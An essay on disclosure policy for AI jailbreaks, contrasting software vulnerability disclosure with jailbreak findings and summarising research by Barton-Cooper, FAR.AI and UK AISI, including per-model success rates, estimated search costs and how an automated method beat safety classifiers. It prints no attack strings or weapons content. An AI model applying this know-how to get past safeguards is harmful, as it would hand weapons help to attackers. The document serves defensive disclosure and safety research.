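# Keeping hazardous AI exploit details unpublished after a fix

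## Background: why software flaws are published after a fix

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its maker never intended, such as reading private files or running commands on someone else's computer. Independent researchers find many of these mistakes, and over some thirty years they have developed a custom for handling them, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines it as telling the public about a flaw only after telling the maker and giving them enough time to deal with it. Under this fix-then-publish bargain, the researcher stays silent until the flaw is fixed and is then free to publish.

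Researchers now apply the same practice to AI models, where the finding may be a piece of text that gets a model to help with a weapon. It is much less clear that publishing such a finding after a fix is a good idea than it is for a software flaw.

### One flaw, from private report to public exploit

React is a popular toolkit for building websites. On 29 November 2025, a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, privately told Meta, the company behind it, that an attacker could run commands without logging in on many servers that used React. *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025) gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the highest on the standard scale.

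A four-day embargo, or agreed period of silence, followed. Meta and Vercel (whose Next.js framework has React built in) used it to prepare patches and warn some hosting and firewall companies, so many sites were partly protected before the flaw became public. On 3 December React released the patch with a public advisory that listed the affected versions and urged everyone to upgrade, but did not include a working attack. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, left the section on how the attack worked empty, with a note that he was giving people time to patch.

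That second silence lasted about thirty hours. Fake exploits circulated first, and Davidson warned that administrators who tested their servers with one might wrongly conclude that the servers were safe. Then another researcher posted a real exploit, which the security company Rapid7 confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Davidson released his own several hours later. On 5 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were already using.

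Attackers may not have needed any of this code. Socura, another security company, reported in an alert that attempts against decoy servers began within hours of the patch, before a working public exploit existed. It thought the attackers had either known about the flaw already or worked it out from the patch. Either way, holding back the details after 3 December gave defenders an extra day or so at best, and perhaps no extra time against the most skilled attackers.

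Publication also helped uncover two other, milder flaws. Researchers found them while trying to break the new patch, though they failed to revive the original attack. React (2025), in *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components*, told users on 11 December to upgrade a second time.

### What each party gets

The maker gets time. How much varies a good deal: React needed four days, while the usual deadlines run to 45 or 90.

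A researcher who reports a flaw gets credit and can credibly threaten to publish if the maker doesn't fix it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that passes reports between researchers and makers, credits the reporter by default under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC also says in the policy that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public on their own to force a repair. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a formal model in which whoever sets the length of the protected period before disclosure influences how fast the maker patches and how good the patch is. This only works if the researcher can publish without the maker's permission.

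Publishing a flaw's details gives defenders (the administrators who run the software, the companies that write scanning tools, and other researchers) something to test against. The fake React exploits are a small example of what happens without it. Publication also helps more slowly, according to the disclosure FAQ of Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used products. Its researchers use published exploits to argue for structural changes that remove whole classes of bug, and newcomers learn the trade from them.

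Finally, publication lets the public judge the maker. Project Zero labels a report "Deadline-Exceeded" when the maker ran out of time, and CERT/CC publishes the maker's own statement beside its notes, even when the statement disputes CERT/CC's assessment. Judging the maker requires almost no technical detail. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero, the team names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting, and withholds everything else until later. The public can therefore learn that a maker is slow while the attack is still secret, which matters for anyone considering withholding part of a finding permanently.

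### How publication became the norm

These terms were hard to agree on. The US government funded CERT/CC in 1988 in response to the first major virus outbreak on the internet, according to O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process*. For years, CERT/CC had a reputation for caution. Advocates of "full disclosure" opposed it. They wanted flaws published whether or not a fix existed, because they believed that attackers would find them anyway and that makers only acted under pressure.

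In October 2000 CERT/CC moved closer to the advocates of public disclosure. CERT/CC (2000) told the security mailing list Bugtraq that it would now publish every reported vulnerability 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual circumstances. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that this might end a dispute of more than a decade. One critic told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a fix helped attackers, who don't need that long, but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides.

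Under the new policy, CERT/CC would publish flaws but would still refuse to publish code that exploited them.

For over a decade, Google's researchers let software makers choose the publication date. Google uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for this arrangement, but others also use it for disclosure under a deadline. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Google's Project Zero team, which began in 2014, instead gave makers 90 days to release a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team now waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes. If not, it publishes at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace for a maker that is nearly done. The team set a deadline because of the risk of rediscovery, which is when someone else finds the same attack independently. A slow fix harms nobody if only the maker and the researcher know of the flaw,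 but neither can be sure of that. Willis (2020) wrote that the team regularly reported flaws that real attackers turned out to have already found and used.

### Whether the threat to publish makes makers faster

Project Zero's own record looks impressive. Google (2015) reported that makers had fixed 85% of 154 repaired bugs within 90 days, and 95% of the more recent ones. By July 2025, the team had handled 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and published only 95 without a patch. One maker responded 40% faster than it had seven years earlier.

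These numbers have no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway as the industry matured. Project Zero also concedes that some makers moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may only reflect a change in which flaws were fixed first.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how long software makers took to patch publicly known flaws with how long they took to patch flaws that only the maker knew about. They concluded that disclosure speeds patching. They shared their data, and The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed it, using 2,242 records from 2001 to 2003, of which 2,081 ended in a patch.

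After adjusting for severity, year, size of maker and whether the code was open source, the blog estimated that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch on average than public ones, and 63% longer in a revised model, though it called its model's fit very poor. Before adjustment, public flaws stayed open longer than private ones. The blog's explanation is that people tend to report the most severe flaws privately, and makers fix those first.

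The blog doesn't address a further problem with its reanalysis, which used a Cox proportional hazards model. This type of model estimates how likely a patch is to arrive on a given day if none has arrived yet. A positive coefficient ordinarily means a shorter wait, and the published coefficient for private reporting is positive. The averaged figure of 35% would then mean that private reports were patched sooner, as in the raw data. The reanalysis therefore can't count as support for the original paper unless the blog has described its variable backwards.

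The evidence that publication pushes software makers to fix flaws promptly consists of one dedicated study, using data more than twenty years old, and the consistent but uncontrolled experience of the people who set disclosure deadlines. This evidence is decent and probably right about the direction of the effect, but it is little help in estimating how much of that pressure would remain if researchers announced a flaw on schedule but withheld the exploit.

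### Jailbreaks, and the safeguards they get past

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is trained on a huge amount of text, some of it about weapons, drugs or malicious code. The developer, the company that makes and serves the model, uses several safeguards to keep that knowledge from users who mean harm. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It may add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that screen the user's messages and the main model's replies, and can cut a reply off. Staff can also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and close them, or limit the riskiest capabilities to customers they have vetted.

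A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Some jailbreaks defeat only one layer of safeguards, so the model stops refusing but a classifier still catches the answer. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so whoever has it doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each one. The attack string is the exact text that carries out the jailbreak.

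A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, which is a separate property from being universal. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

CERT/CC has already put jailbreaks through the ordinary software procedure. On 6 March 2025 it began notifying developers of two jailbreaks that worked on several major AI services with nearly identical wording. Fifty days later it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which named both reporters and described the two methods in general terms. According to the note, various developers had changed their services to block the attacks, but it lists the status of six of the seven companies as unknown, with no statement from them.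 CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be of low severity in themselves, and the procedure seems reasonable for findings of that kind. It is much harder to judge whether it would suit a universal jailbreak that reliably produced weapons-relevant help.

### The assumption that exploit details go stale

Fix-then-publish works only if exploit details lose most of their danger once users have installed the fix. For software they usually do, because a patched server no longer contains the fault. The React patch, for example, withstood attacks by skilled people. Secrecy would also achieve little, because attackers study patches and, as Google Project Zero puts it, "quickly establish the full details" whatever the maker and the researcher try to withhold. Most published exploit code also needs much more work before it can hurt anyone, since Project Zero typically releases one part of a longer chain of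 attacks.

Each of these supports is weaker for an AI model. Fixing a flaw may involve retraining the model or changing its design, and Cattell and colleagues note that such models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Often a developer can manage only a mitigation, a change that blocks or weakens an attack without necessarily removing its cause, and researchers have to check whether the attack still works. Unlike a link in an exploit chain, an attack string may need no engineering, so anyone who can paste text could use it.

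The point about secrecy also changes, in favour of withholding details. Most commercial models run on the developer's own servers, so a fix reaches every user at once and outsiders receive no patch to reverse-engineer. This makes the details more likely to stay secret, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer has fixed the flaw or whether the fix works.

Permanent withholding means keeping part of a finding unpublished after the fix with no end date. It is easily confused with a long embargo, which can also continue after a fix but eventually ends. Project Zero has extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, and the longest delay, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, ran to 216 days before the details were published. Longpre and Appel want a coordination centre for AI flaws that would set longer embargoes for sensitive findings and consider requests to extend them, but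 their plan also ends with telling the public. Under any embargo, the details are published by default unless someone asks for more time, and permanent withholding reverses that default. It also weakens the researcher's leverage, because a maker who knows that the exploit will never be published has less to fear from a slow repair. A developer may try to secure that promise early through a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the researcher to reveal findings.

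Software security has some experience with publishing flaws while withholding exploit code. In 2000, CERT/CC promised to publish flaws 45 days after they were reported and to continue leaving exploit code out of its advisories, with no date set for releasing it.

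## Check whether the fix has ended the danger

When a developer tells a researcher that it has fixed a jailbreak, it may mean only that the reported text no longer works on the reported model. Anyone deciding whether to publish the attack has more to find out. In order:

1. Does the attack still work on the reported model?
2. Do close variants of it work?
3. Does it work on other developers' models?
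4. Does it work on successor models?
5. Does it work on open-weight models? Anyone can download and run these, so nobody can patch every copy.
6. Is the elicited output (the dangerous content that the jailbroken model produced) dangerous by itself, whatever happens to the model?

Most of these need only access to the models, though the last may need a biologist or a chemist.

### Why a software patch usually passes

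The React flaw would easily have passed this check. The patch removed the faulty code and withstood attempts to break it. Toolkits that didn't contain React's code never had the flaw. Later versions of React build on the patched code, so the flaw stays fixed unless someone reintroduces it by mistake. An exploit gives an attacker access to a machine, which is useless once the machine is secure again. It doesn't give them a document that stays dangerous to read.

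Unpatched copies of ordinary software also remain in use, sometimes for years, but the owner of an unpatched server is the likely victim and so has a strong reason to install the patch. Someone who downloads an AI model to get help with a weapon is the attacker, and won't install an update that makes the model refuse.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) notes that jailbreaks work through ordinary language rather than conventional software flaws, and so apply to a broad range of systems. A mitigation usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. When the developer trains a successor, it has to apply the mitigation again or hope that newer safeguards block the same attacks.

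### One template, 23 models

In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research programme MATS, was planning to release some research code when he noticed that he could turn a prompt in it into a jailbreak. He needed two or three hours to make it work reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. The resulting jailbreak was a template with a gap for any harmful request. He began reporting it to developers in September 2025 and published his results a year later.

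For the published test, he used 179 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. He gave them to 23 models from seven developers, none of them OpenAI, both directly and inside the template. Where possible, he ran each model with and without reasoning (working through the problem in writing before answering).

The nine most vulnerable models fully complied with 84% to 100% of the requests inside the template. Three recent Anthropic models (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5) fully complied with none, although the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had complied with all 179. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave one answer that was scored as a success, probably by mistake.

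Some developers have fixed the vulnerability and others have kept releasing new models without addressing it, but it can be hard to tell which have done so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that one of them emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Grok 4 had been among the easiest models to jailbreak that autumn. When he tested it again, it complied with 11% of the requests, and the newer Grok 4.5 gave a single, partly complete answer. He doesn't know whether SpaceXAI acted on his report or improved its safeguards for other reasons.

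Barton-Cooper published each model's success rate, a breakdown by type of weapon, and short excerpts from the answers with the quantities and procedures removed. He also named the general types of technique the template combines and cited earlier work on each. He withheld the template and the explanation of how it uses those techniques. AI safety institutes and affected developers may request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

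He decided that this much was safe to publish because none of the techniques was new and defenders and the public should know which models were vulnerable. The template was different because a malicious person could use it unchanged. He worried that naming the weakest models would send attackers to them, but that risk seems smaller than it sounds, since an attacker can find a weak model by trying a few.

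His scoring has limits. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded every answer with a published rubric that measures how specific and convincing it is, and he counted only perfect scores. A fluent recipe that wouldn't work could still score perfectly. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok models. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but the biologist judged that the models had given extensive, actionable detail on topics with a particularly high risk of misuse. The review didn't cover the other kinds of weapon or other developers' models.

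Barton-Cooper also estimates that the grader got about 1% of the successes wrong, and his main results come from a single run. Some models answered a few of the requests without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 answered 15, mostly on the grounds that the information was well-documented public knowledge. These problems matter little when comparing 0% with 99%, but they mean that a handful of successes on an otherwise resistant model is weak evidence that the jailbreak works on it.

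### The reported model and close variants

The result of retesting the reported model can depend on its settings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied with none of Barton-Cooper's requests when reasoning was on and with about 20% when it was off. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have thought its model immune. Models also answer the same text differently from one attempt to the next, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the fix worked.

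Close variants are a bigger problem, and the best evidence on them comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected publicly circulating prompts to work poorly if copied word for word, because developers patch exact texts that have spread widely. They write that the underlying mechanism does transfer when it is used in a new prompt. So they assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and tested new combinations of them.

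There are more than 100 million possible combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. In July 2026 they ran all 1,500 against the flagship models of four developers. The test included 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Testing ran in three stages to save money. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Combinations that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests, and any that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

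| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

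The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 answers that people had labelled. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes, far too few to produce a 75% success rate by accident, but they missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were random, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76% on average, barely enough to count. Timm and colleagues didn't directly check whether the answers were accurate.

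Grok 4.5 resisted Barton-Cooper's template almost completely, but it was the most vulnerable model in FAR.AI's audit. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on it. A researcher who retested only the original template would have concluded that the danger was nearly over.

Barton-Cooper's own experiments point the same way. He removed the template's six components one at a time, on older models with reasoning off. One component turned out not to matter on any of them. Removing the most important one took Claude 3.7 Sonnet from complete compliance to almost none, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with 47% of the requests. A filter that recognised only that component might therefore stop the attack on one model and merely halve it on another. (Removing a component also shortens the prompt, and he couldn't fully separate the two effects.)

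Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They therefore dispute a statement they attribute to Google, that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". FAR.AI's results partly support both views. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every combination, so broad defences are possible, but Timm and colleagues think those defences took more than a year of repeated improvement. A developer with layered safeguards can perhaps extend them quickly to a new class of attack, but one without them has to build them first.

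Passing the variant check can only mean that a serious search for variants found none. The audit left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be the most effective against well-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's tests, help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's success rates reached 88%.

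### Other developers, successors and downloaded models

Barton-Cooper's template transferred widely, and the nine models most vulnerable to it came from five developers. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can look for another that will help. The least protected capable model available to them therefore matters more to the decision to publish than the model in the original report.

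Successor models are harder to predict. In Barton-Cooper's data, most developers' newer models resisted his template better than their older ones:

| Developer | Model, oldest first | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | no test |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 22% |
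| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 23% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |

DeepSeek's newer model did no better, and other developers' newer models can improve in one area but not in others. Among the expert's combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

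A new model is sometimes less safe than its predecessor. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, another FAR.AI publication, examines requests to persuade people of harmful things rather than jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35% of the requests on the worst topics, such as mass murder and torture, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them.

More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak either. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Resistance seems to depend on how much a developer invests in safeguards, which an outsider can't forecast. A researcher who finds that an attack has stopped working should expect to test it again when the next model comes out.

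Open-weight models stay dangerous longer after a fix. Five of the nine models that Barton-Cooper found most vulnerable were open-weight: three from DeepSeek, plus Kimi K2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Their developers can release safer versions, and the newer open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 resisted his template better. But anyone who has already downloaded an older model can keep running it indefinitely. Classifiers on a developer's servers don't help, because the downloaded copy never connects to those servers.

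An attack that works on an open-weight model may not need to stay secret forever. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can interfere with how it produces text, and may not need a jailbreak at all. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the harmful requests for their audit. A published template adds little for a person with those skills. It adds more for someone who can only paste text into a window, provided the model is capable enough to give them dangerous help. A researcher should therefore ask how much dangerous help the most capable vulnerable open-weight model could give such a person. If it could give little, the attack's success on that model is a poor reason to withhold the details permanently.

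### When the output is dangerous by itself

David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. The chatbot described how to make a pathogen resist known treatments and how to cause more casualties with it, according to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, which cites reporting by the New York Times. The company made some changes, but Relman thought they were insufficient. He has refused to name the pathogen or the company.

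Even a perfect fix would not have made the chatbot's answer, which Relman already had, any less dangerous. The answer was text, and it would be just as useful to an attacker who had never seen the model.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say the answers reflect publicly available information and don't enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Alex Sanderford of Anthropic told the New York Times that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. That is a fair point about much of what a jailbroken model writes, and the errors that SecureBio's biologist found support it.

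But it doesn't hold for every answer. Digital Trends reports that biology and terrorism experts who examined real users' conversations with ChatGPT judged some of the information dangerously accurate. A researcher usually can't tell whether an answer is dangerous, and asking an expert means showing the text to one more person. Publishing the full answer would add very little to what the public learns from a success rate and a redacted excerpt. In a doubtful case, it is sensible to withhold the output even if the attack no longer works anywhere.

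### Whether known techniques leave anything to hide

One objection to withholding Barton-Cooper's template and FAR.AI's combinations is that if every technique in an attack is already public, an attacker can look up and combine the techniques, so withholding the result only inconveniences honest researchers.

The exact text of an exploit helps a skilled attacker very little against a poorly defended model. Barton-Cooper got his template to work on one model in an afternoon, and a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny independently arrived at a similar prompt. Secrets are less valuable when others can rediscover them like this. FAR.AI's expert got 77% of the hand-built combinations to work on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

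For most people, the hard part is assembling the techniques into an attack that works. Only 6.3% of FAR.AI's random combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although all of them came from the same stock of techniques. Off-the-shelf attacks can also be fairly weak. When Maple and colleagues applied known attacks to eight open-weight models, unsafe answers rose only from 11.08% to 18.65%, and three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The comparison with Barton-Cooper's results is rough because the requests in Maple and colleagues' study covered much milder harms as well as weapons. Still, a working combination clearly contains information that a list of its parts does not.

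A withheld attack is therefore worth roughly what an attacker would have to spend to find another as good. For Grok 4.5, that is $58 for someone with FAR.AI's tools and more for someone without them. For Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be at least $14,000 by the same method, so a working attack on either would be well worth withholding even if every part of it were familiar. FAR.AI's tools may be more sensitive than any single attack because they can keep producing new attacks.

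Maple and colleagues also withhold their exact prompts, templates and code, even though they developed no new attacks. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from the public version of their audit and gave the full version to developers before release. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can apply for the full version.

### What each outcome implies

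The outcomes below are ordered from easiest to hardest. They cover only the attack, because output that is dangerous by itself should stay unpublished in every case.

| Outcome | What the tests show | What to do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed everywhere | The attack and a serious search for variants fail on every capable model, in every mode, including open-weight models | Publish in full, as for a software flaw |
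| Fixed only as worded | The original text fails but close variants succeed | Publish the existence of the attack and the success rates; withhold the text and the details that would help someone rebuild it |
| Fixed by some developers | The attack fails on the reported model but succeeds on others | Tell the remaining developers privately; withhold the text until they have fixed it, but don't let them delay a general account |
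| Fixed, then back | The attack fails on the current model and succeeds on its successor | Report it again; withhold the text and retest with each major release |
| Open-weight models remain vulnerable, but give little dangerous help | The attack fails on hosted models and succeeds only on weak downloadable ones | Publish most or all of it, unless a more capable open-weight model turns out to be vulnerable |
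| Cannot be fixed | The attack succeeds on a downloadable model capable enough to give an unskilled person dangerous help | Withhold the text with no end date; publish the finding and the evidence for it |

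## Divide the finding and decide what each part reveals

A researcher whose attack still works on at least one model can usually publish part of the finding, because some of the information in a jailbreak report would barely help an attacker. The table below splits a finding into eight parts and gives a default disclosure level for each. The defaults assume that the jailbreak gives weapons-relevant or similarly dangerous help, that the developers have been notified, and that at least one capable model is still vulnerable. "Restricted" means that developers get the material and that vetted applicants may get it under stated terms (managed access).

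| Part | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the attack | A reason to run tests and press for a fix | Confirmation that a search can succeed | Publish on schedule |
| Affected models | Customers and regulators know whom to press | Somewhere to aim | Publish names and overall success rates; be slower to publish results by type of weapon |
| Severity | A way to rank this problem against others | A hint about whether the attack is worth rebuilding | Publish the grade and the general reasons for it |
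| Class of technique | Other developers can test for it and design against it | A direction to search in | Publish if an expert would still need weeks to build the attack; otherwise delay it or describe it more vaguely |
| Working details | Enough to reproduce the attack and check a fix | Most of the work already done | Restricted |
| Attack string | A test of one exact wording | A ready-made attack | Restricted |
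| Automation code | Testing at scale, before and after each fix | New attacks whenever a fix blocks the old ones | Restricted, with the tightest limits |
| Elicited output | Evidence that a subject expert can assess | Dangerous content that needs no model | Withhold permanently; publish a score |

Withholding the attack string hurts defenders less than it seems to, because a developer that blocks one wording may still be vulnerable to close variants.

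Researchers can fairly easily leave out the elicited output and still publish a useful study. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes with code, model weights and a verdict on the answer to every prompt, but not the answers themselves. The release identifies each prompt by its number and source in a public dataset, so other researchers can look up the prompts and rerun them. They can't check the verdicts against the original answers.

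Deciding whether to publish the class of technique is much harder, because naming it reveals only a research direction for some attacks and nearly the whole attack for others.

### Grading severity

Anthropic has published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It runs from level 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to level 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

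A grader places a jailbreak on the scale by scoring it on four axes and adding up the scores. The sum gives a provisional level, which the grader may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to require a response by itself, and a weakness that will take a long time to fix. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0.

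The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed four axes of its own after the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives no scores or weights, but most of its axes resemble Anthropic's:

| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond available tools | Unlocks: how harmful the content is, and whether it was otherwise out of reach |
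| How many requests does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across fields |
| How easily can someone get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Does it last through a long interaction? | No axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out itself |

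Depth is a useful addition for cyberattacks, where a model may have to work through many steps without refusing.

In Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. The grade of an unpublished jailbreak therefore leaves out much of the harm that publication would do. A researcher using the scale to decide whether to publish should grade the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the planned publication were already out. If the second grade is much higher, the publication reveals too much.

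CNAS's diffusion axis suits the second grading better because it distinguishes openly published techniques from openly published prompts. CNAS also wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to grade reported jailbreaks and authorize their disclosure, which would largely take the decision away from the researcher.

### Why weapons need a different scale

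Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find this flaw. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, Anthropic would grade the jailbreak as more severe than it would today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would get level 0.

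That makes sense for software. Attackers learned of the flaw as word spread, but defenders also learned to scan for it and install the patch. By the time the jailbreak was worthless to an attacker, the flaw was much less dangerous.

When someone publishes details of a biological or chemical weapon, attackers learn just as much, but defenders get no patch. Suppose that a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous and someone posts the answer online. The jailbreak would then add nothing to what an attacker could look up, so its level would fall to 0 under Anthropic's rule. That level would describe the jailbreak correctly, but the world would be more dangerous than before the leak. A researcher could therefore lower the finding's official severity by publishing the output.

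Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks, so this isn't a fault in it. But anyone who adapts it for weapons should grade the output separately, by the harm it could do if public, and shouldn't lower that grade merely because the text has leaked.

The capability axis would also need to change. Anthropic asks whether the output is useful to experts as well as novices. That is a reasonable test for hacking, since novices can already download plenty of tools. For a weapon that few people know how to make, turning a novice into a competent amateur might matter more than saving an expert some time.

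Anthropic gives a lower score to a jailbreak whose outputs are often wrong, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the correct ones. An attacker can test code quickly by running it, but testing a laboratory procedure takes equipment and time, so errors probably protect the public better in biology than in hacking.

Maple and colleagues have already written most of the questions that a weapons scale would need. When they decided what to release from the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, they considered the worst realistic harm from each kind of content rather than the typical harm. They asked:

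- How severe and widespread would the harm be, and could anyone reverse it?
- Does the content have a lawful use?
- Do attackers mainly lack information, or do they mainly lack materials?
- How sophisticated are the people likely to act on it?

The question about materials could separate weapons that a single scale would group together. A written recipe adds less to the danger when the ingredients are very hard to obtain than when knowledge is the main obstacle. Maple and colleagues put indiscriminate weapons in the group where specialized knowledge is the obstacle.

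### UK AISI's release of an automated attack

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a good example of how to divide a finding. It reports that the institute automated the search for universal jailbreaks. The method got past two of the strongest defences in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the Anthropic system and had fully broken it only once.

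UK AISI tested the jailbreaks on questions about biological misuse and scored the answers by checking for specific technical details. With some additional prompting, the average score rose from 0% to 68% against Anthropic's system and reached 75.6% against OpenAI's.

Finding the jailbreaks cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, so someone who had the code could perhaps replace a blocked jailbreak for a few hundred dollars. But UK AISI's search took 660,000 queries against one system and 800,000 against the other, on accounts that the developers had agreed not to ban. An ordinary account that was flagged so often would probably be banned quickly.

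UK AISI told both developers at least six weeks before it published. They reproduced the attack with its help and began work on defences. It then divided the finding as follows:

| Part | UK AISI's decision |
|---|---|
| Existence, affected systems, success rates and costs | Published |
| Class of technique | Published the general idea, and the kind of monitoring that should help against it |
| Working details | Withheld some details of the algorithm |
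| Attack strings | Withheld those that beat the two commercial systems; published one complete example from a simple test setting |
| Automation code | Withheld |

UK AISI gave three reasons for publishing at all. First, the attack exploits a basic property of classifiers, so no single patch will remove it, and many organisations besides Anthropic and OpenAI need to know about it. Second, the central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar. Third, the results point to a practical defence of looking for suspicious patterns across many requests rather than judging each one alone.

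A weakness that nobody can patch is a reason both to publish and to withhold. Defenders need to know about it, but a detailed recipe would stay useful to attackers for years, so it is sensible to publish the idea without the details.

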